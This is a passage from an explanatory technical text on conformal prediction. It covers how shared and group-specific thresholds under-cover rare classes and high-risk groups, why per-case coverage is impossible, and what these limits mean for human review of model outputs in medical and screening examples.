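The method helps, but most of the gap by confidence and rank remains. Trust is an imperfect substitute for rank. Their rank correlation was −0.53 on ImageNet and only −0.29 on the long-tail version of Places365. The method can also miss errors because it measures distances in the network's own representations, where an image that the network has thoroughly confused with another class may lie close to that class.

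On ImageNet, the smooth threshold made sets five times larger on average, but its gap by confidence and rank was almost the same as the simpler version's. Much of the increase in size depends on the score. With RAPS, average set size rose only from 3.0 to 5.8, for a similar improvement. When the score was one minus the probability, it rose from 2.1 to 98.4.

The paper states its formal guarantee for every combination of a confidence interval and a trust interval, but its proof establishes coverage only within each confidence interval and each trust interval separately, because the functions it uses depend on one of the two at a time. Part of the reported gap is also harmless, because it counts over-coverage as well as under-coverage, and the sets here always contain the correct label when the top label is right. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers measures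 that separate over-coverage from under-coverage.

Kaur and colleagues also tried the method on Fitzpatrick 17k, a dataset of clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, without giving it the patients' skin types. Coverage for the worst-covered skin type rose from 86% to 87%, with a standard error of one percentage point, so there was little or no measurable benefit. The average prediction set grew from 27 labels to 30. With sets that large, few cases are likely to skip review under either method.

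### When more flags make a group's accepted answers worse

Lowering α produces more flags and usually makes the remaining accepted answers more reliable on average, but it can make them less reliable for a particular group of cases. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain when this happens in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They studied plain confidence cut-offs, but their argument also applies to conformal flags when there are two labels and no empty sets, because the flag is then a confidence cut-off.

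Give each case a margin: the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here is on a scale where 0 means a coin toss. With a cut-off τ, the system accepts right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or below, and it flags everything in between. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most m, then

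accuracy among accepted cases = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Raising τ removes cases from the middle of the distribution, so accuracy among the accepted cases depends on how much lies in each tail. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition, as bell curves do, stricter flagging never lowers this accuracy if the group's accuracy before any flagging is at least 50%, and never raises it otherwise. The table shows the effect for two invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

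| | No flags | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group with mean margin 1: accepted | 100% | 52% |
| Accuracy among accepted | 84% | 96% |
| Group with mean margin −0.5: accepted | 100% | 38% |
| Accuracy among accepted | 31% | 18% |

In the second group, missed errors still fall from 69 to 31 per 100 cases because people now review most of the group's cases. But an accepted answer from that group is even less likely to be right than before.

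Jones and colleagues found this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where a model had to recognise blond hair. Blond men were rare in the training data, and the model classified fewer than half of them correctly. The more confident it was about blond men, the more often it was wrong. On MultiNLI, a language task, accepting only the more confident half of all cases improved accuracy in every group, but unequally. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Results on chest X-rays were mixed. Models had learned to recognise fluid around the lungs partly by the tubes used to treat it, so they did worst on patients with fluid and no tube, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed.

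Training the model to do well on its worst group largely solved the problem in these experiments, because the groups' margin distributions became similar. This method requires group labels during training, and small gaps remained on two of the five datasets.

Later work supports the 50% rule but shows that it depends on the confidence score. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. The images showed waterbirds and landbirds, some pasted onto the wrong kind of background. For one of the models, OpenAI's CLIP, the table shows how the worst group's error rate among accepted images changes as the system accepts fewer images.

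| Text descriptions and confidence score | About 90% accepted | About 80% | About 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species names; lead over runner-up | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| "Waterbird" and "landbird"; lead over runner-up | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| "Waterbird" and "landbird"; top label's raw score | 52.5% | 51.2% | 50.4% |

In the second row, stricter flagging raised the error rate among the worst group's accepted images, even though the rate over all accepted images fell from 27.9% to 24.6%. The other two models showed the same pattern. The lead over the runner-up partly depended on whether the bird matched its background. With the species names, swapping in the other kind of background changed the lead 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as swapping in a different background of the same kind. The top label's raw score was less sensitive to the kind of background, and stricter flagging based on that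 score slightly lowered the worst group's error rate.

The raw score isn't a better choice in general. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six kinds of setting, Sahoo and colleagues found that at about 80% acceptance, the error rate in the worst setting was 5 to 7 points higher with the raw score than with the lead over the runner-up.

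## Which groups and classes are under-covered in practice?

Split conformal prediction applies one threshold to every case, but models find some groups harder than others. If the threshold is q, the coverage of group g is F_g(q), the share of the group whose right answer has a score of q or less. Calibration fixes only the average over groups, weighted by each group's share π_g of all cases:

Σ π_g F_g(q) ≈ 1 − α.

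Suppose a hospital applies the threshold of 0.70 from the biopsy example to 1,000 new biopsies, which fall into three invented groups.

| Group | Biopsies | Coverage | Misses | Lowest coverage the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 700 | 97% | 21 | 86% |
| Previously treated patients | 200 | 80% | 40 | 50% |
| Rare tumour type | 100 | 61% | 39 | 0% |

There are 100 misses in total, so overall coverage is 90%. The last column follows from the fact that a group's misses can't outnumber all the misses:

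P(miss | group g) ≤ min(1, α/π_g).

The rare tumour type makes up 10% of biopsies and α is also 10%, so the threshold could miss every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The routine group makes up 70% of biopsies, so its miss rate can't exceed 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

A designer can use the same bound to choose α. Setting α = 0.1π guarantees at least 90% coverage in a group that makes up a share π of cases. For a group with a 1.7% share, this gives α = 0.0017, which usually means very large prediction sets and a lot of review.

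### The Alzheimer's audit

The bound describes the worst case, and real groups may do much better. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. A model uses data from a single visit to predict a patient's brain, protein and cognitive measurements 12, 24 and 48 months later. Conformal prediction puts a band around each forecast, and a later visit counts as covered only if all its measurements fall inside their bands.

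The audit used two research cohorts, ADNI (400 people) and OASIS-3 (658 people), and two forecasting models. No patient appeared in both the calibration and the test data. Zhong and colleagues examined nine attributes, including genetic risk, age, race, diagnosis and symptom severity. For each attribute, they chose the highest-risk group before looking at its coverage. Neither sex was clearly at higher risk, so they chose men. OASIS-3 had only eight of the attributes, which left 17 pairs of cohort and attribute, or 68 combinations across the two models and two error levels.

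In 57 of the 68 combinations, coverage for the highest-risk group fell more than one percentage point below the target. According to the abstract, the shared threshold caused all 57 shortfalls, but the count seems to include combinations in which only a separate threshold for the group fell short. The shared threshold fell short in 44% of combinations, or about 30 of the 68, and separate thresholds fell short in 71%. Zhong and colleagues attribute these failures to two causes.

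The shared threshold under-covers groups with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that their worst forecasts are much worse than other groups'. These groups need a higher threshold to reach 90% coverage, so the shared band is too narrow for them. More calibration data can't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the shared threshold more precise. Among groups with plenty of data, coverage tended to fall as the threshold they needed rose relative to the shared one (a correlation of −0.83).

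Setting a separate threshold for each group fails when a group is rare. A threshold at the k-th smallest of a group's n calibration scores covers a new member with probability k/(n+1). A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 calibration patients, and the usual convention gives smaller groups infinitely wide bands. Zhong and colleagues used the group's largest score instead, because an infinite band is useless to a doctor. This lowers coverage to n/(n+1), which is 90% for nine patients and 67% for two. Among ADNI patients with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate thresholds covered only 58% of visits at a 95% target, while the shared threshold covered 96%. Under the usual convention, many of these patients would have had infinite bands, which a review scheme could flag.

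### Clinical and demographic groups

With the shared threshold, groups defined by clinical risk (genes, diagnosis or severity) fell short by 6.1 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Demographic groups had an average shortfall of 0.0 points, but the results for individual groups don't support the conclusion that age, sex, race and education are irrelevant here. The table shows coverage for one of the two forecasting models at a target of 90%.

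| Highest-risk group | ADNI | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy of APOE4 | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Aged 80 or over | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| At most 12 years of education | 91.1% | 85.8% |
| Men | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| Non-White | 95.1% | 90.7% |

In both cohorts, people aged 80 or over had lower coverage than people with two copies of the risk gene. Zhong and colleagues report shortfalls of about 5 points for the oldest patients and up to 9 points for those with little education. The average gap across demographic groups is zero because other groups, such as non-White patients in ADNI, had coverage above the target.

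For this model in ADNI, coverage in the five clinical-risk groups fell short of the 90% target by only about 3 points on average, so much of the 6.1-point clinical average must come from the other model or the other cohort. Coverage was lowest, at 82.5%, in the group with the most severe symptoms on a dementia rating scale, but that figure is based on just 40 visits.

Coverage was even lower for patients with two risks. Among ADNI patients who carried APOE4 and had severe symptoms on that scale, the shared threshold covered 64% of visits at a 90% target. For carriers with an Alzheimer's diagnosis, it covered 78%. These groups are very small, so the percentages are rough. But doctors would most want reliable forecasts for patients like these, and a scheme that flags wide bands could miss them because their bands are too narrow.

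### Rare classes

A class is also a group, for example all the biopsies that really are cancer. Rare classes tend to be under-covered by a shared threshold even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose 2% of trucks have a certain fault, and one truck's sensor readings raise the odds of that fault tenfold. The probability of a fault is still only about 17%, so the label "fault" gets a score of 0.83 and the threshold may well exclude it.

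Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured under-coverage on four datasets of molecules. They split each dataset at random into training, calibration and test data ten times. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, did the same for 15 tabular datasets with seven types of model. The table shows the four molecule datasets and two of the tabular datasets, all with one threshold and a 90% target. The third column is calculated from the α/π bound.

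| Rare class | Share of cases | Lowest coverage allowed | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's | 46% | 78% | 89.4% |
| Molecules that can't enter the brain | 23% | 57% | 64.8% |
| Credit card clients who default | 22% | 55% | 57.7% |
| Molecules that are toxic in a cell-stress test (Tox21) | 16% | 38% | 38.9% |
| Drugs that failed trials because of toxicity | 8% | 0% | 4.2% |
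| Trucks with a failing air pressure system | 1.7% | 0% | 0.8% |

When the two classes were nearly the same size, there was no gap to speak of. In the other rows, coverage was close to the lowest value the guarantee allows, so the rare class took most of the misses it could possibly take. Averaged over all 15 of Singh and colleagues' datasets, coverage of the rare class was 30.5%. The cumulative-probability score raised this to 55.6%, which is still far below 90%. (They chose the datasets for their imbalance, so these averages don't describe a typical task.)

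Poorly calibrated probabilities weren't the main cause of the under-coverage. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov's random forest had an average calibration error of only about 4 points on the brain-entry data. A neural network that uses molecular structure covered the rare class in that data about as badly as the random forest, at 63.3%.

The effect of a rare class's low coverage on oversight depends on whether the missed cases get empty sets or sets containing only the wrong label. On Tox21, the average set had 1.12 labels. With two labels and this score, sets average more than one label only if the threshold is above 0.5, and then no set can be empty. Every missed toxic molecule therefore had a set containing only "non-toxic". A scheme that accepts single-label sets would pass about 61% of the toxic molecules without review.

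Coverage looks even worse for the failing trucks, at 0.8%, but most of them would probably still reach a technician. A good model is right about far more than 90% of trucks, so coverage can only fall to 90% if many prediction sets are empty. The failing trucks are probably among those with empty sets, because the model is less sure about them than about healthy ones. Singh and colleagues send empty sets to a person. Across their datasets, the average set size (1.04) and the flag rate (12.5%) imply that about a third of the flags were empty sets. If a scheme instead fills empty sets with the model's top label, some of the failing trucks could pass as healthy.

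When there are many classes, prediction sets can leave out the rare ones almost completely. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used photographs of 1,081 plant species, a few very common and most rare. At 90% overall coverage, 421 species had coverage of 50% or less. The average set had only 1.57 names, so set size was little help in spotting the problem. Coverage figures for individual species are often unreliable, because more than two-thirds of the species have fewer than ten test photographs. But Ding and colleagues found similar overall results on a reduced version of the data with 100 test photographs per species. Most of the threatened species in the collection are among the rare ones.

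### Skin disease and skin type

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained five networks to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion and calibrated each on ten random draws of 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the usual harmless finding, and below it for melanoma and every other class. They show this only in a graph, so the exact size of the melanoma shortfall is hard to state.

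Mehrtens and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a model that covers 92% of white patients and 62% of Black patients. Measured gaps between skin types are much smaller. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) used the Fitzpatrick 17k photographs of skin conditions. At α = 0.1, their index of the difference in coverage between skin types was 0.026 with a shared threshold and 0.024 with one threshold per type. They describe the index as an average difference between pairs of groups, which would make the gap with a shared threshold 2.6 percentage points. However, their formula divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. If they calculated the index that way, the average difference is only about 0.9 points.

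Kaur and colleagues measured coverage by skin type and by disease on the same photographs. With a shared threshold, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 1.9 points across skin types and 7.7 points across diseases. Part of the 7.7 points is noise, because the test data had only about 22 images per disease. With samples that small, the average gap would be about 5 points even if every disease had exactly 90% coverage. Chance also accounts for more than 1 of the 1.9 points across skin types, so the real difference between skin types may be close to zero.

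A more recent study offers weaker evidence of equal treatment. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, built a skin lesion classifier on a large pretrained model from Google and set an 80% coverage target. For men and women in three age bands, they report that the right label was among the top two in the set for 80% to 100% of images in each class. They also report overall coverage almost exactly at 80%. These results are hard to reconcile. A label among the top two in the set is covered, so no class should have coverage below 80%, and an average of 80% then leaves little room for any class to be well above it. They give no table of coverage by age or sex that could resolve this.

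### Difficulty matters more than demographics

Other studies also find modest demographic gaps. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports coverage between 86.7% and 92.3% across 12 groups defined by race and education, against a 90% target. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes a model whose prediction sets averaged 1.41 labels for men and 1.37 for women. Coverage was at least 92% at every clinic except one with 13 patients, where three misses lowered it to 77%. Several racial groups in that study had fewer than 30 people, too few to rule out a substantial gap.

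By the formula at the start of this section, a group is under-covered when the right answer scores above q in more than a fraction α of its cases. A high score means that the model gave that answer a low probability, so groups defined by something that makes cases hard for the model, such as severe illness or a rare diagnosis, are likely to be under-covered. Age, sex and race matter to the extent that they correlate with this difficulty, as age seems to for the oldest patients in the Alzheimer's audit.

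Coverage can look adequate across the usual demographic categories while the hardest cases remain badly covered. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) points out that even when women and men have equal coverage, coverage can still differ widely between occupations within each sex. Rare classes are even harder to check, because a hospital can look up a patient's age or severity score in advance but learns the true diagnosis only after someone has made it.

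## Why can no method guarantee coverage for every case?

A hospital could try to close its coverage gaps one group at a time. A method with conditional coverage would be simpler, because the 90% would hold for each patient. But although the marginal guarantee needs few assumptions, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data has to put almost every answer into almost every set, unless the same inputs keep recurring.

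### The theorem and its proof

An input is an atom if a new case has a positive probability of having exactly that input. A blood type is an atom, but a biopsy image effectively is not, because no two images match to the last pixel. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no method can guarantee coverage at each input that is not an atom and still give useful prediction sets. If the answer is a number, such as a blood pressure, Vovk shows that the guarantee would make the prediction set infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α at almost every such input.

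For labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in their textbook, state the result for data without any atoms. If a method has conditional coverage for every distribution, then

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every label y, right or wrong.

In the first example, the model called biopsy A benign with a probability of 0.90. To guarantee coverage for every case at α = 0.1, a method would have to include "high-grade" in that biopsy's set in at least 90% of the possible draws of labelled cases.

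The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that in the real world, biopsies like A are always benign. The second world is the same, except that one case in a million has an exact copy of A's image and is high-grade cancer. Any new case with exactly this image is high-grade in the second world, because only the added cases have it. The guarantee holds in every world, so in the second world the set for A must contain "high-grade" with probability at least 90%.

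But a sample of 1,000 labelled cases has at most a 0.1% chance of including one of the copies. Without a copy, the sample looks just like one from the real world, so the method must return the same sets. So in the real world, the set for A contains "high-grade" with probability at least 89.9%. With n labelled cases and copies at a rate of ε, the bound is 1 − α − nε. Collecting more data doesn't help, because we can make ε small enough for any n to bring the bound as close to 1 − α as we like.

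Vovk's proof changes all the answers inside a region of inputs so small that almost certainly no labelled case falls in it. The proof doesn't need planted duplicates, which could be criticized as artificial.

The bound applies to easy data as well as hard data. Well-behaved data look the same as data with a rare exception that hasn't appeared yet, so a method that guarantees coverage for every case can't reserve large sets for data that look strange.

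The bound also can't be improved, because a trivial method attains it. For each case, the method returns all labels with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 1 − α for every patient, although it uses no information from the model, the data or the patient.

### What the guarantee would cost in review

Each label is missing from the set with probability at most α, so for any two labels, the probability that at least one is missing is at most 2α. The set therefore contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α. A set that contains both is not a singleton, so the case needs review. At α = 0.1, people would have to review at least 80% of cases on average, however easy the cases were and however good the model was.

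The minimum share of flagged cases rises with the number of labels. With K labels, a set omits at most Kα labels on average. A singleton omits K − 1, so at most a fraction Kα/(K − 1) of the sets can be singletons. The table lists the lowest possible flag rates, counting empty sets as flags.

| α | Two labels | Three labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
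| 0.01 | 98% | 98.5% | 99% |

A method that guaranteed coverage for every biopsy at α = 0.1 could accept "benign" only when its prediction set left out "cancer", which may happen at most 10% of the time. The same limit applies to accepting "cancer", so at most 20% of cases could skip review. Only one of the two labels is right for each case, so at most 10% of cases could skip review with the right label. A method that reached the 20% maximum would therefore get at least half of its accepted cases wrong.

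Olsson and colleagues' prostate scheme, described earlier, flagged 22% of biopsies at α = 0.001. To guarantee coverage for every biopsy at that level, it would have had to flag at least 99.8%. For the same reason, a product that works on images or detailed records, flags a modest share of cases and is said to need no assumptions about the data can't guarantee coverage for each individual patient.

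### The impossibility as a test without power

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the result from the classical theory of hypothesis tests. It treats a prediction set as the outcome of one test per label. Each test checks whether the new case, with that label attached, fits the rest of the data, and the set keeps the labels that the test doesn't reject. Coverage means that the test rejects the right label with probability at most α. For the sets to be small, the test also needs power, which means often rejecting wrong labels.

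Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, for any data distribution. At an input x that has zero probability of occurring exactly, its set must then contain, on average, at least a share 1 − α of all labels. To see why, consider a distribution that matches the real one everywhere except at x, where the correct label is picked uniformly at random. The guarantee holds for this distribution too, so the set at x must include a random label with probability at least 1 − α. The labelled cases never include x, so they have the same distribution in both situations, and the set must include a random label equally often in both. The average size of the set is the number of labels times this probability. For the three-label biopsy model at α = 0.1, that is at least 2.7 labels.

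This version is sharper because the two situations are identical, not just nearly so, and it therefore needs no sequence of ever-smaller ε. It also applies at every input that is not an atom and has cases occurring arbitrarily close to it, whereas Vovk's result allows exceptions with total probability zero. But Tibshirani and colleagues assume slightly more than Vovk does, because they require coverage at every possible input. The key inequality, which is decades older than conformal prediction, comes from a 1955 paper by Charles Kraft, who credited it to Le Cam.

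### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

It may be enough to guarantee coverage for every group that isn't tiny, rather than for every individual case. Barber and colleagues studied this weaker goal, which requires coverage of at least 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, coverage must be at least 95% in any group that includes at least a tenth of the patients, however their records are used to define it.

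An easy way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at the stricter error level αδ. As the previous section showed, a group's misses can't outnumber all the misses, so a group that makes up at least δ of cases has a miss rate of at most αδ/δ = α.

In the example, αδ is 0.005, so the method has to run at 99.5% marginal coverage to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of the patients, including groups nobody has thought of.

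Barber and colleagues call the resulting intervals extremely wide. Their width depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from 95% to 99.5% coverage widens the interval by 43%, from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard deviations, which a hospital might well accept. If the errors have very heavy tails, such as those of a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, the same increase in coverage more than triples the interval's width.

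Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve with marginal coverage 1 − t. If the inputs have no atoms, any method that meets the weaker goal for every distribution has an average length of at least

the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

The number c accounts for methods that run at an even stricter level, cαδ, and then replace a few of their intervals with empty sets at random, which sometimes lowers the average length. With c = 1 there are no empty sets, and the bound is L(1 − αδ), the length of the best possible interval at level αδ.

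In the bell-curve example, the minimum is at c = 1, so the average interval must be at least ±2.81 standard deviations. If the errors have the same spread for every patient, ±1.96 standard deviations would give each patient 95% coverage, but a method that has to work for every distribution can't assume equal spread.

No method can guarantee coverage for every case because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, when inputs never repeat, protecting every group of inputs also means protecting every group of outcomes. Suppose a hospital's 1,000 labelled cases and its next patient all come from a register of a billion people, each with a unique record. Drawing from the register is almost the same as drawing fresh cases, because the chance of picking anyone twice is about 0.05%. Some people in the register will have a very unusual response to treatment. Their records form a group of inputs, so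 if they make up at least a share δ of the register, the method must cover 1 − α of them, even though good intervals normally leave out such rare responses.

For oversight, the most interesting group of outcomes is the model's own errors. Suppose the model's top label is wrong for 10% of cases, and a method meets the weaker goal with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Its sets would then contain the right label for at least 95% of those errors, so at most 5% of them could pass as singletons. A review scheme should catch confident errors this way, but the guarantee offers no way to do so without much more review. The straightforward method is to use a much smaller α.

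### Limiting the kinds of group

Patients mostly care about people like themselves, not arbitrary groups of unrelated records. Barber and colleagues therefore also considered coverage for a restricted collection of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. Whether a method can achieve this depends on how flexible the collection is, which they measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

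The VC dimension of a collection of groups is the largest number of cases from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Groups of the form "older than t" have dimension 1, because with two patients of different ages, no such group contains only the younger one. Age bands can pick out any subset of two patients of different ages. With three, no band contains the youngest and the oldest without the one in between, so the dimension is 2. If each patient's record consists of d measurements, the dimension is d + 1 both for groups of patients within some distance of a given point and for groups on one side of a straight cut through the space of measurements. The collection of all possible groups has no finite dimension.

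For each new patient, Barber and colleagues' method finds every group in the collection that contains the patient and at least roughly a share δ of the calibration cases. It computes a threshold for each group and uses the largest. This gives the promised coverage for any collection, but if the collection is very flexible, some group will usually contain mostly badly predicted cases, and the largest threshold will be huge. There may also be too many groups to check, and Barber and colleagues leave efficient computation as an open question.

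They proved that the intervals are close to the best of their kind when the VC dimension is far below δn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration cases. This expression is about 12 when δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. The theorem includes an unspecified constant, so 12 is only a rough indication, but it suggests that even a large calibration set supports only fairly simple groups. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound with a similar trade-off for d non-overlapping groups. A group's coverage error, multiplied by its share of cases, is at most of the order of √(α(1−α) d log n / n). Doubling the number of groups therefore requires roughly twice as much data to keep the same bound.

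At the other extreme, if the dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n now counts all labelled cases, restricting the groups doesn't help and the earlier lower bound applies again. (This theorem requires coverage under exchangeability, which is slightly stronger, and uses a version of the dimension that applies to almost all sets of cases.) A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If we treat these as continuous, even restricting the groups to those formed by a straight cut doesn't help any method with up to about 75,000 labelled images. The two theorems don't cover dimensions between these extremes.

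### What the theorems leave open

If inputs take only a few values, computing a separate threshold for each value can achieve conditional coverage. A triage form with three yes-or-no questions has eight possible combinations of answers, and at α = 0.1 each combination needs at least nine calibration cases. A form with 20 such questions has over a million combinations. The method still works in principle, but most combinations will be missing from the calibration data, so their prediction sets will contain every label and those cases will go to review.

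Text is similar. A prompt to a language model is a string of characters, so every prompt that can occur is an atom, meaning a single input with positive probability. But the proof barely changes for rare prompts. If a prompt turns up once in a million cases and there are 1,000 labelled cases, a method that guarantees coverage for every case must still include each possible label in that prompt's set with probability at least 1 − α − 0.001.

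Assumptions about the data can also make coverage for every case achievable, at least approximately. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small regions and guarantee coverage within each. If the distribution of answers changes smoothly enough from one input to the next, coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow and the regions shrink. With stronger assumptions, coverage can be exact even in small samples. In an example from Tibshirani and colleagues, a numerical answer is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise with constant variance, and the standard regression interval has coverage of exactly 1 − α at every input. These guarantees depend on their assumptions, and a finite sample can't rule out rare exceptions to those assumptions.

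The theorems also allow guarantees for a modest number of groups or classes chosen in advance, because each will appear many times in the calibration data.

Even marginal coverage limits how many cases can have poor coverage, though not which ones. At α = 0.1, at most 20% of cases can have coverage of 50% or less, because otherwise their misses alone would exceed 10% of all cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses this argument, known as Markov's inequality, and the related Cantelli inequality to bound conditional coverage without further assumptions. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, aim for a stronger guarantee that is still achievable. They average the miss rate over the neighbourhood of each case and control the root mean square of these local rates. If that is at most 0.1, no more than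 4% of neighbourhoods can have coverage of 50% or less. However, the guarantee applies to neighbourhoods and not to individual inputs.

A method can have fairly even coverage in practice without guaranteeing it. Vovk ran ordinary conformal prediction on a spam filter at α = 0.05, using eight random splits of 4,601 messages. The prediction sets missed the right label for 2.9% of messages with many dollar signs and 6.7% of those with few, and for 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam. Coverage was uneven, but far better than the worst case the marginal guarantee allows.

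How evenly coverage is spread across cases depends partly on the score, and the score that produces the smallest sets doesn't spread it most evenly. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that, among all methods with marginal coverage for exchangeable data, average set size is smallest when the score is one divided by the true probability of the answer given the input. The usual score, one minus the probability, ranks answers in the same order, so it also gives the smallest sets if the model's probabilities are exactly right, apart from how it treats ties. It keeps sets small partly by leaving hard cases uncovered. Biopsy C, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, got an empty set at α = 0.2. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, coverage for biopsies like C would be zero at that threshold, and a scheme that filled the empty set with the top label would accept a diagnosis that is wrong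 60% of the time.

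## What does separate calibration for named groups repair?

Although no method can protect every case, a hospital can protect groups that it names in advance by calibrating each one separately. It applies the usual threshold rule to the calibration cases from group g alone, say n_g of them, and uses the result for new cases from that group. The rank argument then works within the group:

P(right answer is in the set | group g) ≥ 1 − α.

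Calibrating separately for each named group is called Mondrian calibration. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) explain in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* that the name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings, because the groups divide up the cases without overlapping, like his rectangles. When the groups are protected ones, such as races or sexes, researchers call the goal equalized coverage, a term that *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* credits to Romano and colleagues (2020). Equalized coverage concerns the prediction sets, not the decisions people make with them.

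Suppose separate calibration replaces the shared threshold of 0.70 with 0.45 for biopsies from routine-screening patients and 0.82 for biopsies from previously treated patients. The table shows two more invented biopsies.

| Biopsy | Benign | Low-grade | High-grade | Shared threshold | If routine | If previously treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | benign | benign | benign, low-grade |
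| G | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | benign, low-grade | benign | benign, low-grade |

Separate calibration adds flags for some cases and removes them for others, since it lowers coverage in groups where coverage was too high. Biopsy F isn't flagged for review under the shared threshold, but separate calibration flags it if the patient has been treated before. If the patient is a routine case, separate calibration removes the flag that biopsy G had under the shared threshold.

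### Heart-disease screening

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which respondents to a US telephone health survey had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. Of 442,067 respondents in 2022, 5.7% said they had. The researchers ran conformal prediction at α = 0.1, first with one shared threshold and then with a separate threshold for each combination of sex and age group. The table gives their results for an interpretable additive model. The last two columns are calculated from the others using the two-label equation, assuming that a person reviews empty sets.

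| Age | Coverage: shared → separate | Sets with both labels: shared → separate | Empty sets: separate | Accepted and wrong per 1,000: shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 99% → 90% | 3.5% → 0% | 9.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 40–59 | 95% → 90% | 29.5% → 9.2% | 0% | 46 | 103 |
| 60 and over | 82% → 90% | 58.6% → 71.2% | 0% | 182 | 99 |

The oldest group, which has the highest risk, had the lowest coverage under the shared threshold, and 44% of its singletons were wrong. Separate thresholds raised its coverage to 90% and increased the share of the group flagged from 58.6% to 71.2%. Bin Tareaf and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining singletons were wrong, but the two-label equation gives 0.10/0.288, or about 35%, from rounded figures (34% with coverage to four decimals). The repair nearly halved the number of missed errors in this group, but about a third of the answers that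 nobody checks would still be wrong.

Some of these errors are false alarms, in which the model wrongly labelled someone as having had a heart attack. The study doesn't report the size of each age group, but shares of about 23%, 31% and 46% reproduce its overall coverage and flag rate. With those shares, even if every heart attack had happened to someone aged 60 or over, only about 12% of that group would have had one. Under the shared threshold, 18% of the group got a wrong singleton, so at least roughly a third of those errors were false alarms.

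People aged 40 to 59 did worse under separate calibration, even though the method worked as intended. It targets 90% coverage in each group, and theirs had been 95%, so their flag rate fell from 29.5% to 9.2% and missed errors more than doubled.

In the youngest group, people under 40, the model's top label was right for at least 96% of people, so coverage could fall to 90% only if some sets were empty. If a person reviews the empty sets, 9.5% of the group gets reviewed, up from 3.5%. If the system fills them with the top label instead, nobody in the group gets reviewed.

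Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid that keeps the shared threshold for people under 40 and uses separate thresholds for everyone else. They report that it beat using the shared threshold for everyone, and using separate thresholds for everyone, under every weighting of costs they examined. The next table shows each policy's estimated results per 1,000 respondents, using the age shares above. The last row shows a policy that Bin Tareaf and colleagues didn't test.

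| Policy | Reviewed | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold for all | 370 | 100 |
| Separate thresholds for all | 379 | 79 |
| Hybrid: shared under 40, separate from 40 | 365 | 79 |
| Shared under 60, separate from 60 | 428 | 62 |

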